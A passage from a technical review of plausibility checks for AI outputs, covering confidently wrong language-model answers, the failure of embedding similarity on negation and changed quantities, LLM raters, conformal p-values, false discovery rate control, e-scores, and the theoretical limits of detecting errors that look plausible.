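Likelihood can detect a false answer only if the model gives it a lower probability than true ones. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for false answers that do not get a lower probability. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in slightly different settings. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students prepare for a test, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly.

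They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead in probability over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

The problem was worse in models trained further to follow instructions, the kind most people use. About 20% of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model did not solve the problem, since Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its wrong answers as the 9B version.

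These errors also tended to recur, so rephrasing the question is an unreliable way to expose them. For Llama on TriviaQA, the high-certainty errors from the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of wrong answers of equal size.

The researchers wanted prompts that would produce mistakes, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but Phillips and colleagues found a similar weakness in Qwen3 4B, a model from 2025. Many of its TriviaQA answers, both correct and false, had a semantic entropy of almost zero. Adding a trained probe raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.910, because the probe could distinguish some answers that semantic entropy could not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such plausible errors to training and tests that reward guessing.

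### Distance between embeddings

The main alternative to token probabilities is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is

cosine similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction. A check can use an output's similarity to its source, or to earlier acceptable answers, as a plausibility score. This doesn't require probabilities from the model that wrote the output, so it works on text from any system.

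Embeddings are useful for detecting outputs that have little to do with their source. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes their use in translation, where low similarity to the original sentence suggests that the translation is detached from it. They are much less useful when a small edit reverses the meaning.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes an example sentence about funding that "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the contradiction scores as more similar than the harmless rewording.

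*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn what words mean from the words around them. A sentence and its negation occur in similar contexts. So do two doctors' names or two drug doses, so a wrong name or number may barely change the embedding. In tests reported in *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation confused embedding models in 29% of cases, and swapping the roles in a sentence, so that the same words describe a different event, confused them in 21%.

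Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a check already in use that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the new version if their similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 changes that altered the meaning, and it flagged none. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

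The threshold was far too low, since all 56 changes had similarities of at least 0.83. But no other threshold would have helped much. Even with the best one, chosen on the test texts, sensitivity and specificity averaged at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Changes to quantities or units were harder to detect than negation. The AUC for negation was about 0.44, close to guessing, but for quantities or units it was 0.16 in one set of texts and 0.07 in the other. An instruction with the wrong quantity nearly always looked closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. Changing "must" to "should" was similarly hard to detect. These edits affect a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite may replace almost every word.

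To separate wording from meaning, Frias built pairs in which the reversed and faithful versions shared about the same number of words with the original. On these pairs, the two best of nine embedding configurations distinguished reversals from paraphrases with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore reflect negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it in ordinary text.

Adjusting the check for shared words did not solve the problem. The adjusted check scored 0.75 on the texts used to fit it but only 0.53 on texts written separately. The exact figures are uncertain because Frias's test sets had only ten pairs for each condition and were labelled by one person. Still, the drop is a good reason to test any such check on text from a different source.

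Embeddings can also look much better than they are, depending on the kind of false answer in the test. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) scored answers against their source documents using embeddings and an entailment model together, with each threshold meant to catch 95% of the false answers. When the false answers came from other questions, the check flagged no correct answers. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written false answers that resembled true ones, it flagged every correct answer and 94.5% of the false ones, slightly worse than flagging answers at random. On RAGTruth, a collection of errors from several language models, it flagged 88% of the correct answers.

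*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports a detection rate of 88% to 97% on HaluEval, which seems to contradict this, but its test is much easier than a check in practice. The test compares a true and a false answer to the same question and counts a success when the true one is closer to the question. A check in practice has only one answer and must use the same threshold for every question. When people had written the false answers, the rate on the paired test fell to between 69% and 78%, where guessing would give 50%. An entailment model got 57.5% of these pairs right.

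Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) are more optimistic in *Hallucination Detection*. They found statistically significant differences between the embedding distances of false and correct answers, but the detector they built from these differences was right only 66% of the time.

### Asking a language model for a plausibility rating

A developer can also prompt a language model to rate how plausible a text is. A rating such as 0.85 is text the model generates in response to the prompt, not the probability of the rated text or its distance from known reference cases. A different prompt may give a different number.

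Sinha tested a related method on HaluEval by asking GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer agreed with its source. The model flagged 67% of the false answers and 7% of the correct ones. An embedding-based method with its threshold set to catch the same share of false answers would have flagged about 78% of the correct ones. Because GPT-4o-mini checked the answers against a source, the result doesn't show that a language model can recognise errors from their plausibility alone.

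In *An Interaction Language Model* (June 2026), Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues tested plausibility ratings more directly. Their system looks for causal chains between two physical phenomena, such as from a temperature gradient through diffusion to mass transfer. It accepts a chain only if each step is among 635 causal links that a language model extracted from scientific papers. The researchers then added a second language model that scored chains from 0 to 1 and could reject them.

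The table shows the average ratings on 66 difficult queries, most of which the system should have refused. The last column shows how many of 36 other queries, all of which had valid chains in the collection of links, ended with an accepted chain.

| Rater | Average rating, accepted chains | Average rating, failed chains | Valid queries passed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34 (94.4%) |
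| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.42 | 32 (88.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.72 | 0.25 | 31 (86.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 29 (80.6%) |

All three models rated the accepted chains much higher. This gap may be partly circular, because a rater's rejection could cause a chain to fail. On the 36 valid queries, every rater lowered the pass rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected seven chains even though each step had published support. With so few queries, the ranking of the three raters could easily be due to chance.

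Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a link can rest on a single paragraph. One supported chain runs from a pressure increase through diffusion to mass transfer. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen rated it 0.90, but Claude rated it 0.67, with the objection that pressure alone is not usually the direct cause of diffusion, and a physicist might agree.

The raters were also sometimes too lenient. All three accepted all eight chains that led from a phenomenon back to itself, which the researchers counted as errors. Claude was more helpful on 31 queries for which the collection of links contained no supported chain. The system correctly refused 26 of these without a rater and 29 with Claude as the rater. When the researchers asked Claude to write the chains itself, without the collection, it produced one for each of the 31 queries.

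## Setting the threshold

A developer can act on a plausibility score only after deciding which scores are too low. Methods for choosing this threshold differ in the data they need and in what they guarantee. The simplest needs only an average and a standard deviation, and the most demanding needs examples of real errors.

### Fixed multiples and percentiles

A limit of three standard deviations gives 0.27% false alarms only if the values follow a bell curve. For an exponential curve, which has a long tail on the high side, the rate is 1.8%. Without any assumption about the shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies that far out.

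A small reference set adds another error. With 30 values from a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. If it is 13% too low, a limit set at three estimated standard deviations is actually at 2.6 true standard deviations, and the check flags 0.9% of correct values. Raonić and colleagues set their limit at 1.5 standard deviations below the median, estimated from 32 cases, so it can have both errors.

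Setting the threshold at a percentile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The developer scores a collection of acceptable outputs and sets the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. This works for any score, including likelihoods and reconstruction errors, whose distributions aren't known in advance.

The developer must not set the limit using the same cases that trained the scoring model. Suppose a clinic has 60 acceptable contours, each with 20 normally distributed measurements, and uses all 60 to estimate the covariance matrix and set the limit. The average D² of these contours is about 20, because the matrix fits them closely. New acceptable contours average about 32. A limit that flags 5% of the original 60 would flag more than half of the new ones.

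The developer can set the threshold using a calibration set, a group of acceptable outputs kept out of model fitting and used only for this purpose.

### Conformal p-values

With a calibration set, a percentile can carry an exact guarantee. The developer scores the n calibration outputs and gives each new output a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores no higher than the new score) / (n + 1)

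The check flags the output if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. For a distance score, the developer instead computes p by counting the calibration scores that are at least as high as the output's.

With 199 calibration cases, an output that scores below all of them gets a p-value of 1/200, or 0.005. This is the smallest possible p-value, so a check with a stricter level could never flag anything. If nine calibration scores are no higher than the output's, its p-value is 10/200, which is just low enough to be flagged at the 5% level. The threshold at that level is therefore the tenth-lowest calibration score, and the check flags any output that scores below it.

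An acceptable new output from the same source as the calibration set is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places lead to a flag, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, no matter how the scores are distributed or how poor the scoring model is.

That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average is of little use to someone who has only one set. Across sets of 199, the true rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. It lies between about 3% and 8% in nine out of ten sets, and is above 5% in 46% of them.

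The true rate varies around its target with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(n × level), where n is the number of calibration cases, so strict levels need many more cases. At a level of 1%, even 1,600 cases leave a relative spread of 25%, and a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible.

A developer who wants more certainty can choose a stricter level. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains how to choose one that keeps the true rate below the target for most calibration sets. With 199 cases, moving the threshold from the tenth-lowest score to the sixth-lowest reduces the average rate to 3%. The true rate then exceeds 5% in only about 6% of calibration sets.

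All of this assumes that new acceptable outputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that if someone shuffled the two together, no one could tell from the scores which was which. The figures for a single calibration set also assume that the cases are independent. Two hundred scans from 40 patients hold less information than 200 scans from 200 patients, so with 40 patients the true rate would vary by more than 1.5 points.

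An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. If 80% of patients are adults with a rate of 2%, and 20% are children with a rate of 17%, the average is 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that calibrating each group separately gives each its own guarantee. At a 5% threshold, every group then needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, and the check could never flag anyone in the group.

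Developers can't extend this guarantee to every exact age. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method keeps false alarms at 5% for every exact value of a continuous measurement, whatever the data look like, it flags even an absurd output at most 5% of the time. No calibration patient is exactly as old as the new patient, so developers can't rule out that a strange output is normal at that age. They have to apply the guarantee to age bands instead, or assume that acceptable outputs change smoothly with age.

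None of these guarantees limits how many errors the check misses. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of acceptable outputs would score that low, not that the output has a 3% chance of being correct. If wrong outputs score like correct ones, as potassium values copied from the wrong patient mostly do, a check at the 5% level catches 5% of them.

### Testing many outputs at once

A check at the 5% level flags about 50 of every 1,000 correct outputs. A hospital that checks a whole batch may prefer to limit the share of flags that are false alarms. The false discovery rate is the average of this share across batches, counting batches without flags as zero.

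The usual way to control it is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The software sorts the p-values of all m outputs from lowest to highest and compares the k-th lowest with

limit = target rate × k / m

It then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that output and every output with a lower p-value.

Suppose the target is 10% and a batch of ten outputs has p-values of 0.005, 0.025, 0.030 and 0.090, with the other six above 0.1. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The third p-value is the last to meet its limit, so the procedure flags the first three outputs, even though the second exceeds its limit. If all ten outputs were correct, about 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 of them would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower, which is 10% of the three flags.

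The threshold loosens as more outputs in the batch look strange. If every output is correct, the procedure raises a flag in at most 10% of batches.

The procedure needs a much larger calibration set. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with a target of 10%, the limit for the lowest p-value is 0.0001. With n calibration cases, a conformal p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1), so flagging a single wrong output on its own takes at least 9,999 cases. With 199 cases, no p-value can be below 0.005, which is the limit for the 50th-lowest, so the procedure flags either at least 50 outputs or none.

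A fitted bell curve sets no lower limit on the p-value. Even with only 100 reference cases, it gives a p-value of 0.0001 to any output about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, though 100 cases can't show whether the curve is accurate that far out. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend conformal p-values when clean data are plentiful but accurate models are scarce. They concede that likelihood-based methods may detect more errors when the errors are rare but obvious.

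The p-values in a batch are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually high, every new output looks worse. The procedure's original guarantee covers independent p-values, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate here because the dependence is positive, meaning that the p-values tend to rise or fall together. This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets.

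Adjusted p-values are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment raises every small p-value. With 1,000 calibration cases, for example, 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.005.

To measure the drawback, they tested both versions on seven standard datasets with known outliers, such as fraudulent card payments. They scored the cases with an isolation forest, made outliers 10% of each test set, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 20%. They also used a refinement that estimates how many cases are normal. The table shows five of the datasets. Its last two columns give the 90th percentile of the false share across random splits of the data, so one split in ten had a higher false share.

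| Collection | Outliers found, standard | Outliers found, adjusted | False share of flags, standard | False share of flags, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

The extra certainty barely reduced detections where outliers were easy to find, but it removed most of them on Digits and Mammography. On average, the standard version met the 20% target or came within a fraction of a percentage point of it on all seven collections. Meeting the target on average may be good enough for a team that runs many separate checks.

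The results also show that detection can vary widely even when the error rate is controlled. With the same target error rate, the same method found nearly every outlier in one collection and none in another.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the scores

People often adjust a threshold after seeing what it flags. If a target of 5% produces only three flags, an analyst may try 10%, then 15%. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee then no longer applies, because it covers only a target chosen in advance.

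Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, tested this habit on predictions of how strongly drugs bind to their targets. A flag marked a drug-target pair as worth following up, and it was false if the pair bound too weakly. Their simulated analyst started with a 5% target for the share of false flags and raised it five points at a time until the procedure flagged at least 5% of the pairs. The final target generally understated the true share of false flags.

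Their alternative is an upper limit on the false share that holds for every threshold at once. This works because the conformal p-values of acceptable outputs depend only on ranks, so software can simulate them without any information about the outputs. The software generates random numbers to stand for the calibration set and the batch, calculates the p-values, and counts how many fall below each possible threshold. After many repetitions, it draws a curve that stays above the counts in 90% of the simulations.

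The curve gives an upper limit on the number of false alarms at each threshold. Dividing that limit by the number of flags gives the largest plausible share of flags that are false. For example, if the limit is 40 at some threshold and the check flags 100 outputs there, at most 40% of the flags are false. The limits hold at all thresholds at once with 90% confidence, so the analyst can try as many thresholds as they like.

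Song and colleagues tightened the limit using two facts. If many outputs have low p-values, not all outputs in the batch can be correct, so fewer correct outputs can cause false alarms. And if a looser threshold adds ten flags, at most ten of them can be false.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the limit held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, and on the drug data it did so in 92 of 100. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can be too cautious for someone who needs only one threshold, and that it doesn't account for a difference between the calibration cases and the new ones.

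The adjustment by Bates and colleagues also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold simultaneously, so here too a developer can inspect the calibration scores before choosing a threshold. In their example with 1,000 calibration cases, flagging scores below −0.5 would probably keep the false-alarm rate under 2.5%.

### Thresholds tuned on known errors

A developer with a collection of wrong outputs can choose a threshold that catches most of them. The developer should then test it on other errors, as Brooks and colleagues did, because a threshold tends to perform better on the errors used to set it.

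The ranking argument also works when the calibration set consists of wrong outputs. If there are 99 of them and the check flags everything that scores no higher than the 95th-lowest, a new error of the same kind passes at most 5% of the time on average. This limit may not hold for other kinds of error. If the calibration set uses seeded errors that are larger or cruder than real ones, the threshold lets too many real ones through.

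Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, calibrate on labelled answers from language models. Their method needs a function f that is high for answers likely to be correct. They used models trained to judge answers, but a plausibility score would also be allowed, since the guarantee holds for any non-negative f. For each calibration question i, they take f*ᵢ, the highest value that any wrong answer received, or zero if there was no wrong answer. The e-score of a new answer is

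e-score = (f(new) + Σ f*ᵢ) / ((n + 1) × f(new))

A low e-score is a good sign. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions whose f*ᵢ values add up to 19.8. If the new answer has f = 0.99, its e-score is 20.79/99 = 0.21. Confident wrong answers in the calibration set raise the sum, which raises the e-score of every new answer.

The user accepts answers whose e-score is no higher than a tolerance, such as 0.1. If the tolerance is fixed in advance, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most that tolerance. Scores based on conformal p-values can provide the same guarantee, but users like to choose the tolerance after seeing the scores, and the p-value guarantee does not cover that. For example, if every answer accepted at 0.1 would also have passed at 0.01, the user still cannot claim the 0.01 guarantee.

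E-scores guarantee something that survives the change:

average of (1 if a wrong answer was accepted, otherwise 0) / tolerance ≤ 1

A wrong answer counts as 100 if it was accepted at a claimed tolerance of 0.01 and as 10 if it was accepted at 0.1, so overconfident claims receive heavier penalties.

Dhillon and colleagues tested this on math solutions where human experts had marked the first wrong step, and on answers that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as truthfulness. They let the tolerance depend on the scores and averaged over 100 random splits. The e-scores kept the average at or below one. The p-value scores did so only when the user accepted no answers, and they let wrong answers through more often than the claimed tolerances allowed.

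E-scores and the other method offered the same trade-off between accepting correct answers and excluding wrong ones. The advantage of e-scores is that their stated tolerance can be trusted on average. In return, they were more cautious, and they accepted fewer correct answers when the tolerance could not exceed one.

### How many flags are real errors

A reviewer mostly wants to know how likely a flag is to be a real error, which again depends on the base rate:

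share of flags that are real = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

With the added checks, the Mahalanobis version of the Mayo Clinic check had a sensitivity of 0.892 and a specificity of 0.907. If 10% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags about 89 of the 100 wrong ones and 84 of the 900 correct ones, so about 52% of the flagged outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it flags about 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 92 of the 990 correct ones, and the share falls to about 9%.

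When errors are rare, improving the sensitivity hardly raises the share of flagged outputs that are real errors. Even a sensitivity of 100% would raise that share from 9% to only 10%, while raising the specificity from 0.907 to 0.99 would increase it to 47%. The reviewers' experience also gets worse as the AI system improves, because the system makes fewer errors but the check raises nearly as many false alarms.

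False alarms add up when one case gets many checks. If a patient has 42 contours, all correct, and the check tests each independently with a specificity of 0.907, the chance of no flags is 0.907 to the power of 42, or about 1.7%. So about 98% of patients with no contour errors would get at least one flag, and the average would be 3.9 flags per patient. In reality, false alarms cluster in patients with unusual anatomy, so fewer patients would get a flag, but the average would still be 3.9.

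To limit the chance of any flag on a patient whose contours are all correct to 5%, a clinic could divide 5% by 42 and test each contour at a level of about 0.12%. Conformal p-values that low require at least 839 calibration cases for each organ. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this division can hardly be improved when the checks are independent.

Contours from the same patient are not independent, though, so a clinic can use that dependence by calibrating on whole patients. It converts each contour's score to a percentile of the reference for that organ and keeps the patient's lowest percentile. It then compares that percentile with the lowest one from each of 199 calibration patients. This gives an average false-alarm rate of 5% per patient, however closely the organs' scores are related. The check loses sensitivity in either case, because a contour must look much stranger to be flagged.

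### Weighing errors against reviewers' time

If q is the chance that an output is wrong given its score, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a missed error. Flagging is cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is as bad as ten false alarms, the check should flag outputs with at least a 9% chance of being wrong. If it is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 2%.

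To see how this affects the threshold, suppose the distance scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the sensitivity and specificity above. The table shows the results of other thresholds for 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The costs are in units of one false alarm and exclude the time spent on real errors.

| Correct outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Wrong outputs flagged, of 100 | Cost if a missed error equals 10 false alarms | Cost if a missed error equals 50 false alarms |
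|---|---|---|---|
| 1,571 | 94 | 1,631 | 1,871 |
| 921 | 89 | 1,031 | 1,471 |
| 225 | 71 | 515 | 1,675 |
| 61 | 52 | 541 | 2,461 |
| 0 (no check) | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The threshold with a sensitivity of 89% is the best of these if a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does ten times as much, that threshold is slightly worse than no check, and one that catches only 71 of the 100 errors halves the harm. The level of 0.12% per contour would catch only about 32 errors on these curves, so it would suit a clinic only if false alarms were very harmful.

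The consequences of an error are hard to express in a single unit and differ from one error to another, so a clinic may reasonably use a stricter check for organs close to the tumour.

Reviewers' time also limits how many outputs can be flagged. If each flag takes three minutes, the 1,010 flags in the second row take about 50 hours. A team with only ten hours can review 200 flags, and on these curves the 200 most suspicious outputs would include about 64 of the 100 errors. The simplest way to stay within the limit is to review the worst-scoring 2% of every batch. But a fixed quota doesn't adjust to the number of errors, so the team would review 200 outputs in a week whether there were no errors or a faulty software update had caused many.

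The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every flagged error. If they correct only half, each flag prevents half as much harm for the same amount of work, so the best threshold is one that produces fewer flags. This concern is realistic, because much of the original deviation remained after the physicians in Essen corrected their contours.

### When to reset the threshold

Developers need to reset a threshold when the scores of acceptable outputs change, which can happen for the same reasons that a reference goes out of date. Retraining the scoring model also calls for a new threshold, even if the outputs stay the same, because a score of −3 may mean something different after retraining. If only the mix of cases has changed, and the developer knows how it changed, weighted conformal p-values can correct for the change by giving some calibration cases more weight.

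A change in the base rate, the costs or the available staff doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. But it shifts the share of flags that are real errors, and another threshold may now cost less.

If errors are rare, a clinic can monitor the false-alarm rate by counting the flags that reviewers reject. A 5% threshold should produce about 50 rejected flags per 1,000 outputs, and that number typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance. A count of 70 therefore suggests a true rate near 7%. Conditions may have changed since calibration, or the rate may have been that high from the start, which happens with about one in ten calibration sets of 199 cases. Either way, the clinic should recalibrate, preferably with more cases.

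Outputs that recently passed the check are the easiest new calibration cases to collect, but using only those makes the threshold stricter at each reset. They exclude the lowest-scoring 5% of acceptable outputs, so a new threshold at their fifth percentile flags another 5% of the rest and raises the false-alarm rate to almost 10%. After ten such resets, the rate would be about 43%. To prevent this, the clinic has to add every flagged output that a reviewer found correct to the calibration set.

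## Wrong outputs that score as plausible

No threshold can separate wrong outputs from correct ones if both groups have the same scores. The difference between the two groups' scores limits how well any check based on those scores can work.

### The limit for any check

Suppose a check records certain features of each output, such as a potassium level or the volume and position of a contour. Let p be the density of these features among correct outputs and q their density among wrong ones. The total variation distance, or TV, adds up the excess of q over p wherever q is larger:

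TV = ∫ (q − p), over all places where q > p

The distance is 0 if the two densities are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A check flags every output whose features fall in some region F. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs in F, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs in F. Therefore

sensitivity − false-alarm rate = ∫ (q − p), over F ≤ TV

The inequality holds because any part of F where p exceeds q lowers the integral, and extending F to include any place where q exceeds p would raise it. The limit applies to every scoring method, even though a z-score, a Mahalanobis distance and a neural network give regions of different shapes.

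*Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper on finding hidden structure in networks, gives the same result in another form: the missed-error rate and the false-alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV. The best possible check reaches this limit by flagging exactly the outputs where q exceeds p. Building this check requires knowing how wrong outputs are distributed, but a plausibility check uses only the correct ones.

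If an AI system copies potassium levels from other patients at random, the wrong values have the same distribution as the correct ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then zero, and the check flags wrong and correct values at the same rate. If 2% of all values are wrong, the error rate is also 2% among both the flagged values and those that pass, so reviewing the flagged values is no better than reviewing values chosen at random.

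Real errors are usually a mixture of types. Suppose 30% of the wrong values are slipped decimal points, which never look like correct values, and the other 70% are values taken from random patients. The total variation distance (TV) between the wrong and correct values is then 0.30. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 31% of these errors, however sophisticated its score.

The limit also helps interpret published results. The Mahalanobis version of the Mayo Clinic check had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a false-alarm rate of 0.09, so the seeded errors must have had a TV of roughly 0.80 or more from correct contours. These results depend on the errors the physicist seeded as much as on the check.

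Software that tries to detect AI-written text has a similar problem. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the limit to these detectors. As AI text becomes more like human text, TV shrinks, and every detector loses its advantage over guessing.

### A potassium value that scores better than the truth

Suppose the potassium levels in a reference have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a check flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is anything below 3.0 or above 5.4. If a patient's true level is 5.8 but the AI system writes 4.3, the check passes the wrong value, although it would have flagged the correct one.

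The wrong value, 4.3, is 0.25 standard deviations from the mean, so it passes. The true value, 5.8, is 4 standard deviations away, and the check would have flagged it. On a bell curve, the density at 4.3 is about 2,900 times the density at 5.8. Moving the limits can't help, because any limit on the distance from the mean that flags 4.3 also flags 5.8.

Comparing a result with the patient's earlier values, which laboratories call a delta check, may help catch wrong values that score as plausible. Suppose a patient's potassium usually changes from one day to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the software flags any change of more than 0.9. Whether the software flags today's value then depends on yesterday's value.

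| Yesterday's value | AI writes 4.3 (wrong) | AI writes 5.8 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | fell by 1.4, flagged | rose by 0.1, passes |
| 5.0 | fell by 0.7, passes | rose by 0.8, passes |
| 4.2 | rose by 0.1, passes | rose by 1.6, flagged |

Comparing the output with the patient's earlier value exposes the error if their potassium was already high. If it rose overnight, the wrong value again looks more plausible than the correct one. But if treatment really had lowered the patient's potassium from 5.8 to 4.3, the correct value would look like an error. If the AI system copied 4.3 from last week's result, the comparison may show no change.

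Comparing a value with the patient's earlier ones gives moderate protection against copying from the wrong patient. The difference between a random patient's level and this patient's level yesterday has a standard deviation of about 0.57, compared with 0.3 for a correct value. Flagging differences above 0.9 would catch about 11% of these errors and falsely flag 0.27% of correct values. Adding yesterday's value raises the TV in the general limit from zero to about 0.30, so even the best rule using these two numbers would miss most of the errors at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Rereading the doctor's note, which has the patient's name on it, would catch nearly all of them.

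### How plausible errors arise

The remedy depends on how the error came about.

| Source of the error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary value in the wrong place | Another patient's potassium | Matching both the value and the patient's identity to the original record |
| An answer pulled toward the average | 5.0 predicted for a patient at 5.8 | Testing on unusual cases with known answers |
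| A fluent false statement | A real scientist with an invented birthday | Looking up the fact, and letting the system decline to answer |
| A small shift | Every potassium level 0.2 too low | Measuring samples of known value |
| An error shared with the reference | A boundary in the wrong place in both the AI's contours and the approved ones | A reference that experts made without the AI's drafts |
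| Selection or training to score well | The most typical of ten attempts | A second check that played no part in the selection |

Answers pulled toward the average can pass a plausibility check more often than true values do. Suppose a model estimates potassium from a heart tracing and explains half of the variance between patients. If the model is well fitted, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.4 for real levels. A check that flags values outside 3.0 to 5.4 then flags about one real level in 370 but only about one prediction in 45,000. For patients whose true level is 5.8, the average prediction is 5.0, which passes. The smooth humidity forecasts in Raonić and colleagues' test had the same fault.

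A small shift barely changes the flag rate. If every value is 0.2 (half a standard deviation) too low, the check flags about 0.64% of values instead of 0.27%. The total variation distance (TV) between the shifted and unshifted distributions is 0.20, so a different threshold would not help much with individual values. A laboratory can find such a shift quickly by running a sample whose potassium level it already knows.

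Errors that the AI system shares with the reference are worse, because the check then scores them higher than correct outputs. A reference built from approved AI contours can contain such errors, and so can a reference built from text. Kalai and colleagues note that language models reproduce falsehoods from their training data. A second model trained on the same web pages may well give the same falsehood a high likelihood, so a high score from it is little evidence that the output is correct. Choosing a scorer from another company doesn't make the check independent if both companies trained their models on the same text.

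### Properties that the check does not measure

In molecular docking, researchers can measure plausibility and correctness separately. Docking software predicts how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits inside a protein. The program PoseBusters checks whether the predicted molecule has realistic bond lengths and angles, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether any atoms overlap. A prediction can pass all of these checks and still put the molecule in the wrong place.

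*PocketVina Enables Scalable and Highly Accurate Physically Valid Docking through Multi-Pocket Conditioning* (2025) lists position as a separate PoseBusters criterion. The root-mean-square distance between the predicted and known atom positions must be within 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). This can't be checked for a new molecule, because the correct positions aren't known.

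*Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) uses the 22-test version, which doesn't require the correct answer. Six of the tests check for contact with cofactors or water, and they pass automatically because the researchers' cut-out of the protein contains neither. A prediction can therefore fail only the other 16.

Some PoseBusters tests don't depend on the molecule's position. *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026) reports that molecules docked to DNA and RNA had pass rates of 85.6% for chemical validity, 92.8% for internal shape, and 61.7% for contact with the target. Moving an intact molecule to the far side of the target would not change the first two results. Only the contact results could change, and the molecule would still pass those tests if it fitted well in the wrong pocket. The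 researchers advise caution with the contact figure because PoseBusters was mainly developed for proteins.

*CORAL* (2026) reports position and plausibility together for 130 proteins. Its better model placed 48.7% of molecules correctly, meaning within 2 ångströms, but only 35.1% were both correctly placed and physically valid under the plausibility tests. A weaker version placed only 8.5% correctly, and 6.2% were both correctly placed and valid. About 72% of the correctly placed molecules were valid for each model, so a researcher who saw only that figure could not have told the two models apart. The weaker model's figure rests on about 11 molecules, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

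Measuring more properties can raise the limit if they include the ones the errors disturb. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this on programs that AI agents had written to play games, manage computing capacity and compile reports. They changed each program's environment so that some programs failed, then counted the failures that raised no alarm. One of their monitors, a plausibility check, learned the usual ranges of recorded variables from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a new run went outside those ranges.

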